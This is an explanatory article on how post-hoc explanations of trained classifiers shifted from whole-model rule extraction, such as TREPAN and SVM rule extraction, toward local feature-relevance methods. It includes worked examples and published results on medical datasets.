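# Why explanations of trained models moved from simplification to local methods

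## What simplification and local explanation are

A post-hoc explanation describes how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs, and is produced after training without changing the model. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers usually produced one by building a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, that imitated the whole original model. From about 2008, more of them explained one prediction at a time, often by scoring each input feature. By the end of 2019, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) reported that such methods were increasingly the most adopted for deep neural networks.

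### The models that need explaining

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. During training, an algorithm goes through many inputs whose classes people already know and adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those classes. People can sometimes tell from these numbers why the model gives the outputs it does. In a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, each weight shows how much its feature counts, and the weights are the same for every input. A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe without being able to work out the reasons for them in this way. The main black boxes discussed here are kernel methods and deep networks.

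A kernel method predicts from similarity. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, start from a function k(x, x′), the kernel, which measures how alike two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2s²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width s sets. The model's score for a new input x is then

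f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where xᵢ is the i-th training example (a whole input, not a single feature), αᵢ is the weight that training gives it, and b is a constant offset. The sign of f(x) decides the class. Apart from the offset, this form follows from the way people train such models. If the training objective combines the fit to the data with a penalty on complicated functions, the best function is always a weighted sum of kernels at the training examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the short proof. Split any candidate function into a part made of those kernels and a part orthogonal to them. The orthogonal part changes no prediction on the training data and only adds to the penalty, so the best function has none of it.

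A support vector machine (SVM) is a kernel classifier in which many of the training examples' weights αᵢ are exactly zero. The examples with non-zero weights are called support vectors, and they lie nearest the boundary between the classes.

This formula is hard to read because it lists examples instead of giving weights for features such as age and blood pressure. With the plain dot product as kernel, the sum simplifies to a linear model with a weight for each feature. With a Gaussian kernel, the model is linear only in an abstract space with infinitely many dimensions, where nobody can inspect a list of weights.

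A neural network consists of units, each of which computes y = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), where the xᵢ are the unit's inputs, the wᵢ are its weights and b is its bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, though other squeezing functions also work. Units side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A deep network has more than one hidden layer between input and output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million free parameters. Every parameter can be inspected, but a weight in the fifth layer multiplies a quantity that nobody has a name for.

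### Scope and form

Explanations differ in scope, which can be the whole model or one prediction, and in form, which can be a second model or scores. Discussions of explanation often conflate scope and form.

A global explanation holds over the whole input space, while a local explanation accounts for one prediction and holds at or near one input.

Model simplification explains a black-box model by building a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Below, "simplification" covers the whole input space unless it is called "local". Simplification is usually called rule extraction when the surrogate is a decision tree or a set of IF-THEN rules. Pedagogical extraction only queries the black box, then trains a tree or rule set on its outputs. Decompositional extraction examines the network's internal units and weights, finds rules for each unit, and merges the rules until they no longer refer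 to hidden units.

The other form, feature relevance, gives each input feature a score for its influence, without creating a second model that could make its own predictions. If the features are pixels, colouring each one by its score produces a heatmap.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list "local explanations" beside "simplification" and "feature relevance" as post-hoc techniques, although locality describes an explanation's scope and the other two describe its form. As a result, LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around a single prediction, appears under two headings. Zhang and colleagues object to a similar mixture in an earlier survey, which treated local linear models and whole-network rule extraction as one kind of thing. They keep scope and form as separate dimensions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review that classified more than 200 articles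 proposing new methods, does the same.

Keeping them apart gives four combinations:

| | Surrogate | Feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole model** | TREPAN: a decision tree that imitates an entire neural network | Permutation importance: the accuracy lost when one shuffles a feature's values |
| **One prediction** | LIME: a linear model that imitates the classifier near one input | Gradient: the slope of the output along each feature at one input |

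Scores for a whole model are not new. Permutation importance, for example, goes back to Breiman's work on random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. The distinction between the two lower cells is slight, because the weights of LIME's linear model are themselves feature scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore classify LIME as attribution, their word for feature relevance.

The change runs from the upper left of the table to the lower right, so it combines a move from the whole model to the single prediction with a move from surrogates to scores. A reason for one move may not be a reason for the other. For instance, a law requiring reasons for individual decisions would favour local explanations but not scores in particular, because small local trees would satisfy it as well as heatmaps would.

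### One model, explained both ways

Take a classifier with two features, each of which can be positive or negative:

p(x) = σ(4·x₁·x₂)

Here p is the probability of the class "yes", and the model answers "yes" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. This model is a kernel method with σ applied to its output. The kernel is k(x, x′) = (x·x′)², the stored examples are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their weights are 1 and −1, and b = 0. This gives f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. Someone who saw only the stored examples and their weights might take a while to notice that the model compares signs.

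Simplification shows this with a decision tree that first tests whether x₁ is positive and then, on either branch, whether x₂ is. The tree has three internal nodes and four leaves, and it reproduces every classification (leaving aside inputs where a feature is exactly zero and p is exactly 0.5). But it loses the probabilities. The model gives p = 0.98 at (1, 1) and p = 0.51 at (0.1, 0.1), and both inputs end in the same leaf.

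The local approach computes the gradient, the slope of p along each feature:

∂p/∂x₁ = 4·x₂·p(1 − p)  and  ∂p/∂x₂ = 4·x₁·p(1 − p)

At (1, 1) the gradient is about (0.07, 0.07), so a small increase in either feature raises the probability of "yes". At (1, −1) it is about (−0.07, 0.07), so a small increase in x₁ lowers that probability. Both explanations are correct, but averaging the gradients over data spread evenly across the four combinations of signs gives zero for both features, even though they are the only features the model uses.

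Permutation importance does somewhat better as a summary. Shuffling x₁ across the data cuts the model's agreement with its original answers from 100% to about 50%, and shuffling x₂ does the same, so both features matter. But two equal scores cannot show that the answer depends on whether the signs agree. Sorting the local explanations into groups before summarising them also helps. In this example the gradients fall into four sign patterns, one for each leaf of the tree. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps in a similar way in 2019, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites their method as a route from local explanations to global ones. The loss therefore comes from the averaging, and a large enough collection of local explanations can still contain the rule.

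A gradient also describes the model only near the point where it is computed. Extending the slope at (1, 1) in a straight line to x₁ = −1 gives p ≈ 0.84, but the model's actual value there is 0.02.

### How the tree grows

With n features, each equal to 1 or −1, the same rule becomes p(x) = σ(4·x₁·x₂·…·xₙ). The model answers "yes" when the number of −1s is even. This function, called parity, is very hard to represent with a decision tree.

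With parity, flipping any single feature flips the answer. If a path through the tree skipped a feature, its leaf would collect inputs with both answers and get half of them wrong. Every path must therefore test all n features, so the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, which is 4 for two features, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. Converting the tree to rules doesn't avoid this growth. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) shows the standard translation, in which each leaf becomes a rule whose conditions are the tests on the path to it. Parity needs a separate rule for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sign patterns whose answer is "yes", because dropping any condition would make a rule also cover cases whose answer is "no".

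Decompositional extraction has its own scaling problem, because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even for a single unit. Zhang and colleagues count about 3ⁿ candidate rules for a unit with n true-or-false inputs, since each input may appear in a rule as true, appear as false, or not appear. Twenty inputs give some 3.5 billion combinations. The early algorithms stayed practical by searching only part of that space.

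The gradient for twenty features is still twenty numbers, each 0.07 or −0.07, but they hold for only one sign pattern out of about a million. If one feature changes sign, the numbers for the other nineteen do too.

Parity is a worst case, and a trained classifier may be far easier to imitate. The number of leaves also depends on which tests the tree may use. Some extraction methods allow tests of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". With such tests, a tree can compute parity by counting the −1s, which takes only n + 1 leaves. The example does show that, for a given set of allowed tests, a whole model may have no compact surrogate even when the model itself fits on one line.

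### Fidelity against size

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the model it imitates. It differs from accuracy, because a surrogate that copies every answer the black box gives, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the explanation. It is hard to measure directly, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that researchers normally use the model's complexity instead, which in practice means counting nodes, rules or terms.

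Fidelity and simplicity conflict because a surrogate gets closer to a complicated model by drawing more distinctions, and each distinction adds to what people must read. In the two-feature example, with the four sign patterns equally common, a tree with one leaf has a fidelity of 50%, three leaves reach 75%, and four reach 100%. The tradeoff is much worse for parity on twenty features, where a tree with 100 leaves, already more than most people would care to study, cannot do better than about 50.005%.

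One solution is to require fidelity only over a smaller region. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* defines a surrogate's range of validity as the range where one can expect high fidelity, so a local surrogate needs to match the model only in a neighbourhood. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) explains the hope behind this approach, which is that a model too complex to describe as a whole may follow a few simple rules near one instance, or even be roughly linear there. In the two-feature example, a single leaf has perfect fidelity within its quadrant.

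Researchers disagree about how much size makes a model harder to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that a person can't simulate a rule set in their head if it has too many rules, however simple each rule is. Zhang and colleagues accept this for very deep trees but still count them as interpretable, just as the Linux source code is interpretable even if it overwhelms a developer. Much of this disagreement is about whether the reader wants to understand the whole model or one prediction. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) attributes the appeal of trees to the relatively short sequence of decisions behind each classification, which is a single path through the tree. The parity tree for twenty features has over a million leaves, all of which a reader must consider to understand the model, but the twenty tests on one path are enough to explain why an input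 got a "yes".

This trade-off does not apply neatly to feature scores. They are short, with one number per feature, but they do not classify anything, so fidelity in the sense used here cannot be computed by comparing their answers with the model's. Researchers who moved from surrogates to scores gave up the standard measure of faithfulness and had to find other tests.

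## TREPAN: a neural network rewritten as a decision tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in 1995 at the machine-learning conference NIPS, Craven and Shavlik describe TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network over its whole input space. They measured fidelity, accuracy and size together, so their results show fairly precisely what simplification achieved when it worked well.

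### The searches that came before

The earliest extraction methods searched for rules one candidate at a time. Craven reviews them in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). In 1988 Saito and Nakano tested combinations of input values on the network, shortest first, to see whether each was enough to produce a given class. Fu's 1991 method looked, one unit at a time, for combinations of incoming signals that switch the unit on, and then combined the rules for all the units.

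An example from Craven's thesis shows what such a search finds. A unit has five true-or-false inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. It switches on when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. Three rules cover every case in which that happens:

- x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

The second rule guarantees a total of at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, because x₃ can only increase the total and x₄ has no effect. Without the condition "not x₅", the total could fall to −3, so the rule would be false.

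Testing every candidate rule is easy for five inputs, but n inputs give 3ⁿ candidates, which soon become too many. Within a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether that input raises or lowers the unit's activation, so a search can ignore half the conditions. That leaves 2ⁿ candidates, or about a million for twenty inputs. Sethi and Yoo found in 1994 that testing the largest weights first cuts this to roughly 190,000, but their bound on the number of candidates still grows exponentially.

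Saito and Nakano limited the number of conditions in a rule to keep their search manageable. With 64 features, a limit of three conditions still leaves about 340,000 candidate rules, and a limit of five leaves about 254 million. The limit also produces wrong rules. If the network outputs "yes" only when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all false, a search that allows at most two negated conditions may accept a rule that requires only x₂ and x₃ to be false.

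Towell and Shavlik (1993) instead used a different form of rule, the M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N conditions to hold. In the unit above, the weights 4, 4 and −4 have the same size, so one rule can replace the three: x₁, and at least two of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}. Their method looks for groups of similar weights. According to the tutorial *Understanding the data*, it then sets every weight in a group to the group's average, drops the groups that do not affect the output, readjusts the biases and writes one rule per unit.

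This works only if the weights fall into groups. They tend to in knowledge-based networks, where people set the starting weights from rules they already have. In 1993, Craven and Shavlik's *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* extended the method to ordinary networks by changing the training to pull weights together. Craven later objected in his thesis that a network trained in a special way may be a different and less accurate model, in which case the method doesn't explain the network people wanted to use.

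By the mid-1990s there were enough rule-extraction methods to need a classification. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the one that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in 1995. It compares methods by the form and quality of their rules, how much computation they need, whether they require a special kind of network or training, and how closely they examine the network's internal units. The last criterion separates pedagogical from decompositional extraction. Fu's method and Towell and Shavlik's are decompositional, while Saito and Nakano's is pedagogical. Andrews and his colleagues added an "eclectic" class for methods that examine the units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

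TREPAN is pedagogical, and Craven and Shavlik dropped the search through candidate rules altogether.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem, with the network's own behaviour as the target. A program that learns a tree from data usually has a fixed set of examples, but TREPAN can also run any input through the network to see which class it assigns. Craven and Shavlik call the network in this role an oracle.

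TREPAN first runs all the training examples through the network and replaces their true classes with the network's predictions. If the network classifies a patient with heart disease as healthy, TREPAN labels that patient healthy.

TREPAN then splits the examples, as other tree programs do. Each split divides the data, so after four even splits a set of 300 patients leaves about 19 at each node, too few for choosing a good test. TREPAN therefore adds artificial inputs at each node that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node, and the network classifies them. In the 1995 experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs, real and artificial, before choosing each split.

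The choice of artificial inputs affects where the tree matches the network most closely. TREPAN draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, using frequency counts for categories and a smoothed curve for continuous quantities. Craven chose this method because a small tree cannot match the network everywhere, so it should match it best where real cases are likely to fall. But because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can generate a patient whose age, sex and test results never occur together. In his thesis, Craven reduced this problem by re-estimating the distributions at nodes where they had changed significantly, though he still thought the fix inadequate for one dataset, on telephone faults, whose features depend on one another in known ways.

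Each test in the tree can be an m-of-n expression. TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature, scored by how well it separates the network's classes, and then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, the search can move from "2 of {a, b}" to "2 of {a, b, c}", which is easier to satisfy, or to "3 of {a, b, c}", which is harder. The search continues as long as the score improves.

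TREPAN doesn't let the same feature appear in two m-of-n tests on one path if those tests can be satisfied in more than one way. Without this rule, generating an artificial input for a node could mean finding values that satisfy several overlapping tests at once, which is a very hard problem in general. The rule excludes the compact tree for parity, which counts the −1s with a series of tests on all n features. The search would not find that tree anyway, because no test on fewer than all the features separates the parity classes at all, so the search has no partial improvement to build on.

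Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node where there is most fidelity to gain, which it estimates as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 30% of inputs reach node A, where the fidelity is 0.8, and 10% reach node B, where it is 0.5. Then f(A) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and f(B) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. TREPAN expands A first, although the tree matches the network much less often at B, because the disagreements at A make up 6% of all inputs and those at B only 5%.

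This order matters because the user can stop the tree's growth at any size. If the limit is five internal nodes, the tree has them in the places where they seemed to help most.

TREPAN has two stopping rules. The first makes a node a leaf when the program can establish with high confidence that the network gives nearly all inputs reaching that node the same class. In the experiments, this meant 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs get the same class. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs are enough if the network puts them all in the same class. The second rule is a user-set limit on the number of internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik included it because they expected that in some domains only a very large tree would match the network closely.

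### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. One covered 303 heart patients, and another used the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress to predict each member's party. The other two came from molecular biology. One task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, and the other was to recognise regions that code for proteins. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units, and the trees could have no more than 15 internal nodes. For comparison, the researchers ran C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from the data. All percentages below are for test examples the programs had not seen, and "symbols" means the total number of conditions in a tree's tests.

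| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 57 | 64 | 15 |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
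| Symbols, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Symbols, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

Surprisingly, a tree that copied the network was more accurate than a tree learned from the data on all four tasks, significantly so on all but the promoters task. On the heart data the gap was more than ten percentage points. The likely reason is that the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in the data, and TREPAN could use the network to label as many examples as it needed. However, the choice of tasks favours this result. Craven says in his thesis that he selected tasks on which networks did better than trees, since there is little point in extracting a tree from a network that an ordinary tree can match.

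Craven and Shavlik call the trees close approximations to their networks. That is fair for the heart and voting data but overstated for the promoter data, where the tree and the network disagree on one test case in seven.

The published figures can also be used to work out how many of the network's mistakes the tree fails to reproduce. All four tasks have two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the promoters they disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network is 3 points more accurate, so the network alone is right on 8.65% of cases and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, so for about 60% of its mistakes the tree gives the correct class and can't explain the error. The same calculation gives just over 40% for protein coding, about 17% for voting and about 10% for the heart data. A tree with a fidelity above 90%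 can therefore still miss a large share of the network's mistakes, which someone debugging the network would most want to understand.

TREPAN's trees have fewer internal nodes than C4.5's on every dataset, but TREPAN was limited to 15 and C4.5 had no limit. Counting symbols is fairer, and by that measure TREPAN's trees are about twice as large as C4.5's on the promoter dataset and less than a quarter of the size on the protein-coding dataset. The m-of-n tests alone do not explain the smaller trees on protein coding, because ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees with such tests directly from the data, used 455 symbols on the same task.

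Even a count of symbols can make a tree seem easier to understand than it is. One of the protein-coding trees in Craven's thesis has only two internal nodes. The first tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, each about the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word, and the second tests whether at least 14 of 28 others do. Both tests fit on a few lines, but writing the second as ordinary rules with every condition spelled out would take about 40 million rules, one for each way of choosing 14 conditions from 28. A biologist can apply that test by counting, but it's doubtful that anyone understands it the way they understand "chest pain and high blood pressure".

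The thesis repeated the experiments with a limit of 31 internal nodes and at least 10,000 inputs for each decision. Fidelity on the promoters increased from 85.7% to 89.1%, while the average number of conditions in a tree rose from 23.8 to 105.5. Craven also applied TREPAN to groups of twenty networks that together diagnosed faults in telephone lines. These were large models for 1996, with about 10,800 weights and biases on average, and fidelity was 89.3%.

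### What people wanted an explanation for

The 1995 paper gives two main reasons for wanting a readable model. Designers and users need to know how a system reaches its decisions before they can have confidence in it, and a model may have found relationships in the data that scientists have missed. Both reasons call for statements about the model as a whole. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic system does not yet have a particular patient in mind, and a biologist studying what distinguishes promoters wants to know about promoters in general.

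One of the heart trees in Craven's thesis shows how this could work. Its first test classes a patient as healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold. Most are what a doctor would expect, such as a normal electrocardiogram at rest and no chest pain during exercise. But the list also includes typical angina and a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg/dl. A doctor would surely want to know why those count as signs of health, and a check before adoption should raise such questions. The doctor cannot tell from the tree alone whether the oddity comes from the network or from the way TREPAN built the tree, but can see what to check in the network.

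Reading a tree this way depends on features that already mean something to the reader. "Blood sugar above 120" is a medical statement. The main test in one of Craven's voting trees classifies a member of Congress as a Democrat if they voted a certain way in at least three of six named votes, and anyone who follows politics can judge whether that is plausible. A reader would learn almost nothing from a test on the brightness of one pixel, and keeping a tree of such tests small would not help. The number of features matters too, because a tree with a dozen tests can describe much of a dataset with 13 or 15 features.

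Researchers who worked with images were already using a different, visual approach. In 1993 Pomerleau and Touretzky studied a network that steered a vehicle from a 30-by-32-pixel picture of the road. They moved and turned the road in the picture, recorded how a hidden unit responded, and plotted the result. Craven remarks that such visual methods seemed especially effective when the input was an image. So the type of input influenced the type of explanation well before deep networks were widely used.

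People also already wanted explanations of single decisions. Craven's thesis, citing Gallant, lists this among the reasons for wanting comprehensible models, and says that in some domains people don't need a complete description of the model if they can get an explanation for each case. He thought an understandable model would provide such explanations too, since one can follow a case down the tree. Feature scores also existed. In 1993 Goh varied one feature at a time across its range, measured how much a network's output changed, and averaged the results over the training examples. Craven puts this work in a chapter on related methods because it describes only some aspect of a network. Researchers later came to regard such partial descriptions differently, but the basic technique already existed.

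El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 81 distinct methods that produce rules from networks of this type, published between 1988 and their review, and 78 of them explain the whole network. Their count leaves out methods that only score features, so it can't show how common local explanation was in general.

### What the field could not do by 1999

In 1996 Mostefa Golea showed that some of the difficulty lay in the task and not in the algorithms. Finding the smallest set of IF-THEN rules that exactly matches a trained network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every network. A program that always found the smallest set could also determine whether any input satisfies a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", all of which must hold. That is the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution. A network with one hidden layer can compute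 such a formula, with one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that switches on only when all the hidden units are on. If no input satisfies the formula, the smallest set of rules for "yes" is empty, and otherwise it contains at least one rule.

This result applies to shallow networks, so the obstacle is not specific to deep ones. It also concerns the worst case and exact copies, and TREPAN produces neither exact copies nor the smallest possible trees. The computation needed for each step of growing a tree rises only moderately with the number of features. But Craven could not say how much computation it would take to reach a given fidelity, and he lists this among the method's main limitations. He also lists that TREPAN sometimes fails to find a tree that is both concise and faithful, and that it cannot describe numerical predictions. When he applied it to a network that forecast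 the exchange rate between the dollar and the mark, the tree could describe only whether the forecast was up or down.

The exchange-rate network was also unusual because other researchers had built it for their own purposes and wanted to understand it. As far as Craven knew, nobody had previously applied rule extraction to a network that someone else had developed independently. The field was eight years old by then, and its researchers had mostly applied their methods to networks they had trained for that purpose.

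In the working paper *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) concede that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have after nearly a decade of active research. They argue that readable descriptions of complex models were needed more than ever, and that the field could still matter if researchers turned to issues they had commonly overlooked.

Still, fewer new methods appeared after the 1990s. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that this was because interest in neural networks declined, and that the number recovered in recent years, when the interpretability of networks became an important research area again. If they are right, work on rule extraction slowed before there were many deep networks on which it could fail.

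## Rules extracted from support vector machines

From about 2002, researchers tried to do for support vector machines (SVMs) what TREPAN and its predecessors had done for neural networks. SVMs were doing very well in comparisons of classifiers, and Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, call them the state of the art. An SVM is no easier to read than a neural network, but its training can't get stuck in a poor local solution and the user has fewer design decisions to make.

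Diederich writes in his introduction to the same book that rule extraction from SVMs followed the earlier work on neural networks and adopted much of its motivation. It also adopted the distinction between pedagogical and decompositional methods, and could have reused most of the earlier programs. Martens and colleagues list five methods designed for SVMs by 2007 and fifteen others, including TREPAN, built for neural networks or for learning rules directly from data. All fifteen would also work on an SVM, but researchers had rarely used them that way.

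### Why the formula is hard to read

The boundary of an SVM with a nonlinear kernel is flat only in a space whose coordinates are combinations of the original features. With two features and the kernel k(x, x′) = (x·x′)², the coordinates are x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂², and a person could still read three weights. The same kernel on 13 features gives 91 coordinates, and a cubic version on 64 features gives 45,760. The training program never calculates these weights, because the kernel makes them unnecessary.

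An SVM can have many support vectors, and they are poor illustrations of their classes. In a diabetes experiment that Barakat and Diederich (2005) describe in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, the SVM kept 85 of its 247 training patients as support vectors. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002) point out in *Rule extraction from support vector machines* that support vectors are the training examples that are hardest to classify. A doctor who looked through those 85 patients to understand the model would see mostly borderline cases.

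### A box rule worked by hand

The simplest rule for numerical features is a box, which gives each feature a lower and an upper limit. A very small SVM shows how well boxes can describe a curved boundary. Take three training examples, a "yes" at (0, 0) and a "no" at each of (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the kernel (x·x′)². Training gives each "no" a weight of −⅛ and sets the offset to 1. The "yes" example has a weight too, but its kernel value with any input is zero, so it drops out of the sum:

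f(x) = 1 − ⅛(2x₁)² − ⅛(2x₂)² = 1 − (x₁² + x₂²)/2

The three examples score 1, −1 and −1, and the boundary is the circle x₁² + x₂² = 2. The largest box inside that circle gives the rule

IF x₁ is between −1 and 1 AND x₂ is between −1 and 1 THEN yes, ELSE no.

The box has an area of 4 and the circle an area of about 6.28, so the rule covers 64% of the "yes" region and gets the other 36% wrong. A bigger box would misclassify some "no" inputs as "yes". If its sides ran from −1.2 to 1.2, for example, each corner would score 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, which the SVM classifies as "no".

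Avoiding both mistakes takes more boxes. Fitting the largest possible box into each of the four gaps brings the coverage to 85% with five boxes. That leaves twelve smaller gaps, and filling those in the same way brings the coverage to about 93% with 17 boxes. Some gaps always remain, because the sides of a box run parallel to the axes and most of the circle's edge does not.

An elliptical rule, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2, covers the region exactly. But it is the SVM's own formula rearranged, so it helps only readers who can already understand that formula.

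### Prototypes, boundaries and support vectors

Núñez and her colleagues developed SVM+Prototypes, which extracts rules in the form of ellipsoids or boxes. The method groups the training examples of each class into clusters, starting with a single cluster, and calls the centre of each cluster its prototype. It then finds the support vector in each cluster that lies farthest from the prototype and uses the two points to draw an ellipsoid or a box around the prototype.

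Next, the method tests whether each region overlaps the other class. It splits a region if the prototype or one of the outer points belongs to the other class, or if the region contains a support vector from the other class. In the example above, all four corners of a box from −2 to 2 score −3, so a program that checked only corners would accept the box as a "no" region, although it contains the whole circle. The method splits this box because it contains the "yes" support vector at (0, 0). Regions that pass become rules. The method clusters the examples from the failed regions again, into one more cluster than before, and repeats the process up to a fixed number of rounds. After the last round, it turns all remaining regions into rules, even those that fail.

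Núñez and colleagues tested this on twelve artificial two-class datasets, each with 160 training and 100 test examples. The rules' error rate was never more than four percentage points above the SVM's. The method needed one to six regions per dataset, for a total of 31 when the regions were ellipsoids and 41 when they were boxes. The paper reports error rates but not fidelity.

They also used the iris data, which describe three species of flower by the length and width of their sepals and petals. Over 30 random splits, the SVM's average error was 3% and the boxes' was 4.7%. The best set had three boxes, one per species, but two of them overlap. A flower with sepals of 6.0 by 3.0 cm and petals of 5.0 by 1.5 cm satisfies both the rule for *versicolour* and the rule for *virginica*. Martens and colleagues count such overlaps among the method's main drawbacks, along with the fact that some inputs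 satisfy no rule.

Fung, Sandilya and Rao (2005) avoided overlapping rules by working directly from the boundary, though only for linear SVMs. Their program looks for a box that lies entirely on one side of the boundary and has one corner touching it. Of the boxes that qualify, it takes either the largest or the one that contains the most training examples. It then repeats the search in the regions left around that box until it reaches a limit the user sets.

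Suppose the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1 and one class fills the triangle between that line and the axes. The largest box that fits inside measures ½ by ½ and covers half the triangle. Two smaller triangles remain, and adding the largest box in each raises the coverage to 75%. Repeating this in the four triangles that are left raises it to 87.5%, with seven boxes. A slanted line is therefore about as hard to approximate with boxes as a circle, even though a linear SVM describes it with two weights and an offset.

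Fung, Sandilya and Rao (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Linear Support Vector Machines via Mathematical Programming*, maintain that people can interpret the rules easily but not the original classifier, even though the classifier is a short formula and the rules are a list of boxes. The claim has some merit, because a doctor can check whether two measurements are both below a limit without adding anything up, whereas in a weighted sum a high value of one feature can cancel a low value of another. Their 2005 paper, which included data on detecting lung cancer from medical images, says that rules are important for getting such systems accepted by physicians and approved by regulators.

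The restriction to straight boundaries excluded SVMs with curved boundaries, which most needed explaining. Bondarenko and Jumutcs later tried to remove this restriction by approximating a curved boundary with linear pieces and extracting rules from those pieces (*Extraction of Interpretable Rules from Piecewise-Linear Approximation of a Nonlinear Classifier*, 2011).

Barakat and Diederich extracted rules without using geometry. They took the support vectors, replaced their true classes with the SVM's predictions, and trained an ordinary decision-tree program on the result. They call the method eclectic because it takes the support vectors from inside the model but learns from the model's predictions, as a pedagogical method does.

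### Extraction by questions alone

A purely pedagogical method doesn't need the support vectors. In *Learning-based rule-extraction from support vector machines*, Barakat and Diederich divided each dataset into three parts. They trained the SVM on the first part, used it to label the second, trained decision trees on those labels, and kept the third part for testing. In a doctoral thesis called *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Ren (2008) generated artificial inputs for the SVM to classify, then grew boxes that approximate the region belonging to each class.

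The rules depend heavily on which inputs the SVM labels. In the circle example, a thousand inputs close to (0, 0) would all get the answer "yes", and a tree program would learn nothing from them about where the boundary runs. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) therefore designed ALBA ("active learning-based approach") to generate extra examples close to the support vectors, which usually lie near the boundary. The SVM labels the new examples, and a standard program learns rules from the enlarged dataset. They report that this improved the accuracy and comprehensibility of the rules on several public datasets. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machine Using Modified Active Learning Based Approach* (Raju, Ravi and Farquad, 2010) adapted the method for customer relationship management.

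ALBA still needs support vectors. *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015) removes that requirement by generating the extra examples around training data on which the model has low confidence. The technique works with any model that gives a confidence score, and the study applies it to neural networks, SVMs and random forests on 25 datasets. The extracted rules had significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than rules from ordinary rule learners.

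### Results on medical data

Barakat and Diederich tested both of their methods on the same four medical problems. The table gives their results on test patients. They trained separate SVMs for the purely pedagogical method, shown in the last two rows, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

| | Hepatitis | Diabetes | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 59 | 247 | 223 | 208 |
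| Support vectors | 15 | 85 | 87 | 19 |
| Accuracy of the SVM | 83% | 95% | 74% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 85% | 93% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Fidelity of the rules | 96% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Number of rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Fidelity, pedagogical method | 100% | 93% | 79% | 88% |
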